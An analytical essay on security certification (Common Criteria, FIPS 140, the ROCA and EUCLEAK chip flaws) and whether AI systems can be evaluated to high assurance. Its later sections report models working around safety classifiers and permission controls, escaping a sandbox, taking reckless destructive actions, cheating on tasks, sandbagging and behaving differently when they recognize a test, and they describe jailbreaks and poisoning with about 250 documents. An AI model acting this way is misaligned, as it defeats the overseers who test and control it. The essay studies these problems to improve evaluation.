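An assurance level means little to a reader who doesn't know what the evaluators were checking, and under the Common Criteria the vendor largely decides that. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor writes the Security Target and assembles evidence that the product meets it. A private laboratory then checks the evidence against the target, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. A vendor can therefore leave an awkward feature out of the target, or assume that people who might attack the product won't. One version of Windows earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which is true of few offices connected to the internet. *sec-certs* (2023), a study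 of certified products by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, cites this certification as an example.

The NSA was open about this problem. Michael Jacobs, then its deputy director for information systems security, told Robinson that the vendor selected the target and that buyers should not take a certificate as the NSA's guarantee. He added that modern products and evaluations gave the agency less confidence than equipment it had developed itself over as long as ten years.

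The American answer was the protection profile, a fixed list of requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls, independent of any vendor's design. In 2000, customers (often the NSA, on the government's behalf) wrote the profiles and chose an assurance level separately. By the early 2010s NIAP, which runs the American scheme, was abandoning the levels and accepting products for evaluation only against profiles it had approved.

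Testing products against a shared profile makes the results comparable. Two firewalls that pass the same profile have met the same requirements, whereas laboratories might have tested two EAL4 firewalls for different functions, under different assumptions and with different ideas of what the level demanded. A product either passes or fails, so its vendor has no higher number to advertise. The laboratories in the Commercial Solutions for Classified programme test against profiles of this kind.

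Other countries kept the levels but have limited trust in each other's certificates. In September 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a certificate that members of the worldwide recognition agreement accept only up to EAL2, although a smaller group of European countries accepts higher levels. BSI also says the certificate is "not an endorsement of the IT Product" (BSI, 2024), which is less than the NSA offered for a Type 1 telephone.

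This history supports the sceptics' view of levels, but NIAP still has laboratories test products before the government buys them. It also shows that comparability has drawbacks, because someone has to write a profile for every kind of product, and a fixed list covers only the threats its writers thought of.

### Who pays, what is left out and who bears the loss

The 1970 Ware Report, which led to the Orange Book, recommended that experts acting for the official in charge of a classified system should inspect it. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) used the report to judge the certification of banking equipment. They found that under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the examiner works instead for the vendor, which chooses and pays the laboratory and has every reason to pick one that works quickly and asks few questions.

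As safeguards, a government body issues the certificate based on the laboratory's report and can revoke a careless laboratory's licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence this way, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

Murdoch and colleagues give the example of the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their card PIN. It was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and the requirements for such terminals included a high probability of detecting any bugging device. Yet a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs, and a rear compartment had room for the bug. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had tested the terminal, and were refused the report. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it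 but no government certifier had taken part. The British banking body behind the arrangement called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference.

The IBM 4758, a computer card that banks used to hold their most sensitive keys, had a genuine level 4 certificate under FIPS 140. A thief would have had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation covered only the hardware and core software, not the IBM program that controlled what users could do with the keys.

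That program handled keys of 56 and 112 bits. An attacker could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility, so the program would not release a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit one. But each 112-bit key consisted of two 56-bit halves, and the program didn't check that the halves belonged together. An attacker could have the card generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trial and error (which took two days in 2001), and join them into a 112-bit key whose value he knew. The card would then release its other 112-bit keys encrypted under that one. Finding the halves separately took at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses, whereas guessing a whole 112-bit key could take 2¹¹².

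The Ware Report recommended certifying each installation, including the procedures of the people who ran it, as well as the design. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book, the Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify only designs. This supports the case for approving installations.

Their other point is about who pays when a certified system fails. Ware was thinking of a single department responsible for its own system. In banking, banks, card companies, manufacturers and customers share responsibility, and the customer often gets the blame when money disappears. Banks have asked courts to treat a system's certification as evidence that the customer was careless or lying, often without disclosing the certification report. The customer's expert then cannot discover, for instance, that the evaluation left out the program controlling the keys.

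Murdoch and colleagues want certification reports to be public. They also suggest that where outsiders have to rely on a certificate, the manufacturer should not have unrestricted choice of the laboratory or the type and level of certification. They chose their cases because the products had failed, so the article cannot be used to estimate how often certification fails, but it does show that licensing laboratories was a weak safeguard.

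### ROCA: certified chips with predictable keys

In 2017 researchers announced a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a code library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips, which manufacturers had put in identity cards, laptops and login tokens. Devices with the flaw had held FIPS 140-2 and EAL5+ certificates since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' web page. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues put the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more.

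The library made keys for RSA, a method of encrypting and signing. Each user has two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N*. The security depends on nobody being able to work out the primes from *N*. A safe library picks each prime more or less at random. Infineon's library, probably to save time on a slow chip, built every prime to the same pattern:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

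Here "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*, which is the product of the smallest primes (the first 126 of them, for a 2,048-bit key). *M* is the same in every chip, so only *k* and *a* are secret. In a short, 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62. The prime therefore contains only 99 bits of randomness, which means the library chose it from 2⁹⁹ numbers instead of 2²⁵⁶.

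The pattern also leaves a trace in *N*, so anyone can recognize a weak key within microseconds. To break it, an attacker guesses *a* and calculates *k* using Coppersmith's method, an established mathematical technique. For a 2,048-bit key this would take up to 2²⁵⁴ guesses, which is far too many to try. Nemec and colleagues found that replacing *M* with a smaller number that divides it cut the guesses to about 2³⁴. At the time, renting enough computers to break one key cost at most $76 for 1,024 bits and about $40,300 for 2,048, and half as much on average. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device.

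Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards, and 71,417 of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens (55%) had weak keys. All 4,414 foreign "e-residents" in the sample also had weak keys. The researchers checked 41 laptop models and found that 10 contained a security chip that made weak keys.

In a November 2017 talk, *Attacks against RSA and its Implementations*, the Estonian cryptographers Ansper and Buldas explained how the flaw got through certification. Evaluators certify that a product carries out certain functions according to its specification, not that it is secure against every threat, known or unknown. At the time, nobody knew of a weakness in the fast methods of generating primes, so evaluators would have found nothing wrong with a chip that used one correctly.

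The evaluators may also have seen too little. According to Nemec and colleagues, certifiers received the library only as compiled code, which is surprising at a level where evaluators normally see source code. Nemec and colleagues had neither the source nor the compiled code, but they generated a large number of keys, divided them by small primes and noticed that some remainders came up too often. A laboratory could have run the same test if its instructions had included it.

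Certificates then did little to help the warning reach the people who needed it. In June 2017 a memo about the flaw went to all EU members, but it named two card products and the company that had assembled them, not Infineon. Estonia did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use them to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the connection through certificates. The two products' certificates led them to two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. None of these covered Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same library.

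### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Infineon's library contained another flaw, which affects a different signing method. Roche (2024) estimated in *EUCLEAK* that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years. In that time, the affected chips passed 77 certifications and 27 smaller reviews of changes.

The signing method, ECDSA, uses a new secret number *k* for every signature. If *k* leaks even once, the private key *d* follows by simple arithmetic:

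*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, *h* is a digest of the message, and *n* is a fixed public number, so *k* is the only unknown on the right-hand side. The chip has to calculate the inverse of *k*. Infineon's library did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. As a precaution, the library first multiplied *k* by a random 32-bit number called a mask.

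Roche held a probe over the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals while it signed. He could work out the masked value of *k* from the timing of the divisions. The mask had only 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a computer could try them all. Infineon fixed this by making the mask much longer.

Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular token for logging in to websites. An attacker would have to open the token, record it for a few minutes and return it without the owner noticing. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, and the calculations took a day. The attacker gets a copy of the key for one account, but still needs the password if the site requires one.

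The evaluators are harder to excuse here than in the case of ROCA. The Common Criteria grade the search for weaknesses separately, from AVA_VAN 1 to 5, and these chips were evaluated at 4 or 5. Evaluators look for this sort of leak at those grades, and Roche says they have the source code. The inversion time also varied visibly from one signature to the next, which is what first caught his attention.

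The most likely explanation is that cryptographers believed the algorithm was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper whose authors knew of no such attack on it and therefore considered it safe for that purpose. His own search took two years, with long pauses, and at one point he closed the project as a failure. A laboratory working to a deadline might reasonably have worked on something else.

If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%. Either the chance of finding it was far below 5% or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both. The evaluators examined versions of the same code, often to renew an existing certificate, and believed the same algorithms were safe. Repeating an evaluation adds little if the next team is likely to overlook the same flaws, just as a second language model adds little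 if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Infineon had a patch by July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw, but most chips already in use cannot receive it. BSI issued three new certificates for patched versions of Infineon's TPMs, the security chips inside computers, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI's records show that one of them, dated 2 October 2024 and graded EAL4+, was the product's fifth recertification. BSI told heise online that German identity cards and passports were not affected because none combines an Infineon chip with Infineon's library (*Yubikey cloning attack*).

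Other new certificates are easier to misread. A smartcard chip that BSI certified in 2024 comes with a choice of library versions. In a talk, Roche (2025) listed one of them, 3.34.000, as vulnerable and another, 3.35.001, as new. A buyer who checked only that the chip had a certificate could end up with either. Roche marked nine of the twelve new certificates he showed as covering a vulnerable library.

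### What certification achieves

Defenders of certification can reply that ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous partly because such flaws are unusual. The public rarely hears about faults that evaluators find and vendors fix before a product goes on sale.

Certification can also make attacks harder without preventing them. The attackers of the IBM 4758 went through the uncertified program because the certified casing was so hard to open. EUCLEAK takes skill, equipment and possession of the device, whereas a criminal can steal passwords remotely. Roche strongly encourages people to keep using the affected products rather than switch to something without a security chip. ROCA is the exception, since it could be exploited from anywhere with some computing time.

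Public certification documents also help outsiders find affected products. Roche used them to work out which families of Infineon chips were likely to be vulnerable, and Janovsky and colleagues used them to trace ROCA. For an uncertified product, outsiders often have no list of components to search.

The best data on whether higher grades go with better products come from Janovsky and colleagues. They collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match them with the main American database of publicly known flaws. They calculated rank correlations, which are negative when higher grades go with fewer or milder flaws and reach −1 when that pattern has no exceptions.

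| What the evaluators graded | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Completeness of the developer's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with higher assurance levels had about as many known flaws as the others, but the flaws tended to be less serious. The correlation between assurance level and severity was modest (−0.28), so assurance level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity.

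Evaluation may not explain any security advantage of products certified at high levels. These products tend to be simpler, and their makers may have been more careful from the start. The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, although it found that the common types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software. It also left out smartcards, which hold many of the highest grades, because the smartcard industry seldom reports flaws to the database. Only 13% of the certificates matched any product listed there, so the true number of flaws is probably higher.

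Of the flaws the researchers found, 59% became public after the product was certified. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand. Several other vendors dismissed a flaw as outside the scope of the evaluation, and the reasoning is in a report that the public cannot see.

The data fit a limited defence of certification, which is that close examination removes some of the worst flaws but leaves many lesser ones. That is still valuable for sensitive work, where one disastrous flaw matters more than several small ones, but a high grade doesn't prove that a product has no disastrous flaws.

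### Which failures would carry over to AI

Certification of AI systems would have almost the same problem of scope, since, as Brundage and his coauthors warn, auditors may examine a different system from the one a customer receives. The same remedy would apply. A fixed profile for systems that sort documents could list the tools and connections that evaluators must test, so that every vendor faced the same examination. Vendors who hire their own laboratories would also have the same reason to look for a lenient one.

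People outside the contract could again bear the loss. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier illustration wrongly refuses a claim because the model misread a medical letter. The office might tell the claimant that the system is certified at Tier 3. That tier covers leaks of personal data and hidden instructions, but not how accurately the model reads letters. The claimant cannot know this without the evaluation report.

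Shared components could be a bigger problem for AI systems than they were for chips. Many products may run on one developer's model, so a flaw in that model could affect all of them, including some whose vendors never say which model they use. Each certificate should therefore name the exact model and version. Estonia would have received its warning sooner if officials could have searched for every card containing Infineon's library.

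The difficulty of fixing certified products already in use would mostly disappear with AI systems. Infineon could not repair chips that were already in people's wallets, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours. However, the replacement is a different model from the one the evaluators examined.

Evaluators' blind spots would probably be worse for AI systems. Mathematicians have known Euclid's algorithm for more than two thousand years and cryptographers have studied RSA since the 1970s, yet the laboratories missed both flaws in Infineon's chips. Attacks on large language models have been studied for only a few years. Infineon's evaluators also had a specification of what the chip should do with each input, whereas nobody has written one for a model that picks out urgent reports from whatever it receives.

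## Can an AI system be evaluated to a high grade?

The four positions differ first on how much an evaluator can learn about an AI system. Supporters of a government ranking and of graded audits expect that evaluators with enough time and access could justify high confidence in a system. Supporters of approving each installation would rather not depend on evaluators reaching that confidence, at least for the model itself. Sceptics think no evaluator knows enough to justify a high grade. The NSA gave encryption devices a top grade, and several features of those devices made that reasonable.

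### What an encryption device has and a model lacks

Evaluators of an encryption device start with a short specification. The federal standard for AES describes the whole algorithm in about fifty pages. For each key and each block of input there is exactly one correct output, so a laboratory can feed in published examples and compare the results. No document defines correct output this way for a language model. Developers publish accounts of how they want their models to behave, but these leave most cases to judgement. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test to the question "did the model do the right thing?", which evaluators can answer only after deciding what the right thing is.

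The device also has a fixed design, so each unit made should match the one the evaluators tested. A developer can freeze a model's weights in the same way, but the weights are only part of a deployed system. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone but gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted customers, so an evaluation of one could mislead a buyer of the other. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may summarize a document well once and badly the next time.

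Cryptographers have attacked AES in public for more than 25 years, and intelligence agencies have presumably done the same in secret. Trying every key of the shortest permitted length would take 2¹²⁸ guesses, and nobody has published an attack that does much better. An evaluator who has a language model's weights can also examine its mathematics, which is mostly multiplication and addition, and repeat every step. But no theory lets the evaluator conclude from those billions of weights something like "this model never obeys instructions hidden in a document".

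Finally, evaluators can list the ways an encryption device must not fail. It must not transmit plain text, reveal a key or keep working after someone has opened it. Some AI failures are equally clear, such as sending a top secret report to an analyst with only a secret clearance. Experts can disagree about others even when they have seen the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its higher biology threshold, but complains that the company never made clear what result would have crossed it.

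| What evaluators need | Encryption device | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A short specification | One correct output for each key and input | Guidelines that leave most cases to judgement |
| A fixed design | Every unit should match the one examined | Fixed weights, but varying safeguards, tools and instructions |
| Well-studied mathematics | Decades of attacks on a public algorithm | Simple arithmetic, with no theory linking it to behaviour |
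| Defined failure states | A list that engineers can check | Clear for some failures, disputed for others |

A specification and well-studied mathematics let evaluators of encryption draw conclusions about inputs they will never try, though they still make mistakes, as the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities showed. Evaluators of AI models have to rely much more on testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose evaluators want to show that the report-sorting model makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 reports. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the evaluators need so many successes that a model with that rate would manage them only 5% of the time:

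(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that an AI system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in all to make the same claim.

Somebody also has to know the right answer in each trial. At two minutes a report, an expert would take 1,000 hours to prepare the answers, or about half a year of full-time work. A department could spend that much time on a system that handles secrets. But a service with a million uses a day could satisfy the bound and still fail up to 100 times a day on average. Showing that it fails no more than once a day on average would take three million trials.

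Models do misbehave at rates this low. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission controls, and occasionally starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. About three-quarters of the time, a test of 3,000 tasks would miss a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

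This assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs in real use, and an attacker can ensure they are not. Suppose someone has trained the report sorter to misroute any report containing a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ such sequences. The evaluators' 30,000 reports would almost certainly not contain the chosen sequence, so the model would pass. Anyone who knew the sequence could then make the model misroute any report by adding those five words.

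An attacker who doesn't know of a weakness can search for one. If one hostile input in 100,000 works, someone who tries a million should find about ten and can then reuse the best of them. The failure rate on ordinary reports doesn't affect how many such inputs an attacker can find.

Random trials could not show that AES is secure either, because thirty thousand wrong guesses at a key prove almost nothing. Evaluators trust the algorithm because skilled people have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding a practical one. No AI model has a comparable record.

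### Models that recognize a test

An encryption chip works the same way in a laboratory as in an embassy, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because many models can tell when someone is testing them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from tests. The models' scores correspond to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older ones from the same company.

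Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model might not consider the question unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by examining models' internal activity. In all six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts.

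Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

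*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests a more worrying pattern. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

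Other work suggests that awareness of being tested often has little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they state that they are being tested. It also cites research that treats recognizing a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities, which a model can have to different degrees.

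Awareness probably does not spoil every test, then, but evaluators usually cannot tell which ones it has spoiled. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools found such cases in 43% of the transcripts in Mythos 5.2's automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other results for the effect of awareness.

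Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and cited the strength of the model's evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment, according to Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the same model recognized a test of web research and obtained the answers.

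### Models that do worse than they can

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested whether evaluators would notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which one group prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other three did their best but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion.

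A second group had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were underperforming. It classified one correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models itself, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The result is discouraging, but the experiment was small. Only one group tried to detect the underperformance, and there were only ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice round, so Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. They also note that they trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to underperform by accident or through its own reasoning could be easier or harder to catch.

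The experiment also showed that training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it did not reliably identify which models were hiding ability. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is does not need to know whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training before tests of dangerous abilities, though they warn that it might work less well on models that underperform without having been made to.

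Evaluators still learn more from a model's success on a test than from its failure. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been asked in the wrong way. A certificate that a model has a dangerous ability could therefore deserve a high grade, while a certificate that it lacks one could not.

### Jailbreaks and planted behaviour

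A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said its testers had found broadly effective jailbreaks in every system they examined, though finding them was taking longer. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find such a jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

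Anthropic reported further progress in September 2026. It said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark that tests resistance to hidden instructions, which a claimant's letter to the benefits office might contain.

A work factor of seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes and enough to discourage many amateurs, but it is one working day for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's statement also covers only what its testers found, and they had no proof that there was nothing else to find.

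Saboteurs can act earlier, by planting a hidden behaviour in a model through its training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make each produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

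The experiment is evidence against the assumption, which many people had made, that a saboteur would need to control a fixed share of the training text and that the largest models would therefore be the hardest to corrupt. A department has little reason to trust a model just because its training set is large. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model subtly misjudge reports about one country's navy, since frontier models are much larger than the ones tested and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour.

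### What evaluators say they cannot establish

According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, METR has said that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough by itself. In METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

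More access does not always make an evaluation conclusive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR found hard.

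Developers admit similar limits. Anthropic classified one test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people. It raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

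Outsiders cannot always repeat a developer's tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organization Simula, notes that some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's internal methods or on configurations that its public service does not offer. It adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI or Google on some points.

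AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest of the proposed audit levels, would give auditors far more access. This would help with redacted evidence and tests that cannot be repeated, but auditors would still lack a specification of correct behaviour and a theory of how the weights produce it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers are trying to build part of that theory by working out how a model's internal activity produces its answers. In one encouraging experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

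This is good evidence for giving evaluators deep access. It is weaker evidence that interpretability alone would be enough, because the successful teams could also search the training data and knew there was something to find. An evaluator of a real model doesn't know that, and has to decide when to stop looking. In the sandbagging experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did better than conversation alone. The classifiers correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them, and the evaluators did not know how much to trust the results.

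Developers already use such tools in their assessments. Anthropic reported in its system card for the earlier Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Evaluators would have had trouble distinguishing this from an innocent mistake by testing behaviour alone.

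Researchers can also change a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on frontier models, evaluators could solve much of the problem of evaluation awareness. But they would first have to know that they had found all the relevant activity, and so far they can check that only in models that researchers have trained to hide a behaviour.

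Interpretability therefore helps evaluators find faults more than it helps them rule faults out. The top grade depends on ruling them out.

### Evidence from real use

Another way to address evaluation awareness is to make tests almost indistinguishable from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations with users, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and see how a new model continues it. Because the conversations are real, they cover what people ask and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

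Replayed conversations may still give some signs that they are tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in old conversations with messages from a new model, and the original model's family still affected how much the result looked like a test. Evaluators should measure whether models recognize OpenAI's method as a test, which this result does not establish.

A bigger obstacle for independent evaluators is that they don't have access to real conversations with the models. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about frontier models often rests on private data that only developers hold. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that even a measure of evaluation awareness must be validated with data from real use. A government department would be better placed than most outsiders, because it could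 build a test from its own past reports and never let the developer see them.

Real failures also make good tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It found that improving a model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use, a connection that has yet to be shown for many safety tests. The method only covers kinds of failure that have already happened.

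*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods from their models' training text. Cam presents the idea as promising and mostly untested. The NSA classifies its benchmark of cyber capability for a similar reason, but in Cam's proposal the adversary who might study the test is the model.

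### Claims that evaluators can check well

Evaluators can learn more by narrowing the claim. A safety case requires this, because it breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that the report sorter will not give secrets to the wrong people might rest on smaller claims that the network has no outside connections, that the program checking clearances works, and that the analysts' clearances are up to date. The case need not include a claim that the model behaves well.

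A safety case for the claim that the model judges urgency correctly would look much weaker. It would depend on the assumptions that the test reports resemble future ones, that nobody has planted a hidden behaviour, and that the model works as carefully in use as in the test. Each added assumption also lowers confidence in the case. If a case needs five independent assumptions and the evaluators are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 77% sure that all five hold. Li and colleagues argue that when models can easily recognize a test, a safety case has to allow for the possibility that they would behave differently in real use.

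Evaluators can check some claims almost perfectly, including the identity of the weights. They use a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. With the widely used SHA-256 method, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find a substitute model with the same fingerprint. The evaluators record the fingerprint of the model they examined, and the department compares it with the fingerprint of the model it received.

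The department should calculate the fingerprint on a machine it controls, since a compromised computer could report the expected fingerprint whatever it was running. If the model stays on a provider's servers, some chips can sign a statement of what software and data they have loaded, but the department then has to trust the chip's maker instead. A correct fingerprint shows only that this is the same model, not that the model is free of planted behaviours.

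Evaluators can also check physical isolation with methods that long predate AI, such as tracing cables, looking for radio equipment and measuring stray emissions. A data diode, a hardware link that carries signals in only one direction, can let new reports into the network without letting anything out. Software isolation deserves less confidence. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

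The program that checks clearances is small enough to examine completely. With four levels of marking, from unclassified to top secret, and four matching levels of access, there are 16 combinations, and evaluators can test them all. Real reports also carry special restrictions. If there are 20 of these, and each may or may not apply to a report and to an analyst, there are trillions of combinations. But the rule is still only that the analyst must have a high enough clearance and be cleared for every restriction on the report. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program follows such a rule for every combination, without testing each one.

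### What could carry a high grade now

The table applies all this to the report-sorting system. The grades are for assurance, not strength.

| Claim | Best evidence | Assurance possible now |
|---|---|---|
| The department is running the model that the evaluators examined | A matching fingerprint, calculated on a trusted machine | High |
| The network has no outside connection | Physical inspection | High |
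| No analyst receives a report marked above their clearance | Proof and complete testing of a small program | High, if the markings and clearance records are right |
| The model rarely misjudges ordinary reports | Tens of thousands of trials on the department's own past reports | Moderate, for a stated failure rate |
| The model resists hidden instructions and jailbreaks | Attacks by skilled testers | Low against a state, better against amateurs |
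| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Poor test results, even after training to draw the ability out | Low |
| Nobody has planted a hidden behaviour | Records of the training data, and interpretability | Low |
| The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | Replayed conversations and monitoring of real use | Low |

A developer's protection against theft, which RAND grades from SL1 to SL5, belongs in the upper half of the table because evaluators can examine it with established computer security methods, although the protection itself may be limited in strength.

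The high-assurance claims all concern things around the model, while the low-assurance claims concern the model itself. Supporters of graded certification are right that some parts of an AI system could earn a high grade today, and sceptics are right that the model's behaviour could not. On an accurate certificate, the report sorter might earn a high grade for keeping secrets inside the building and a moderate one for sorting ordinary reports correctly, but it could not be given a useful grade for sorting reports that an enemy had written to deceive it.

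## Can a certificate keep up with a changing system?

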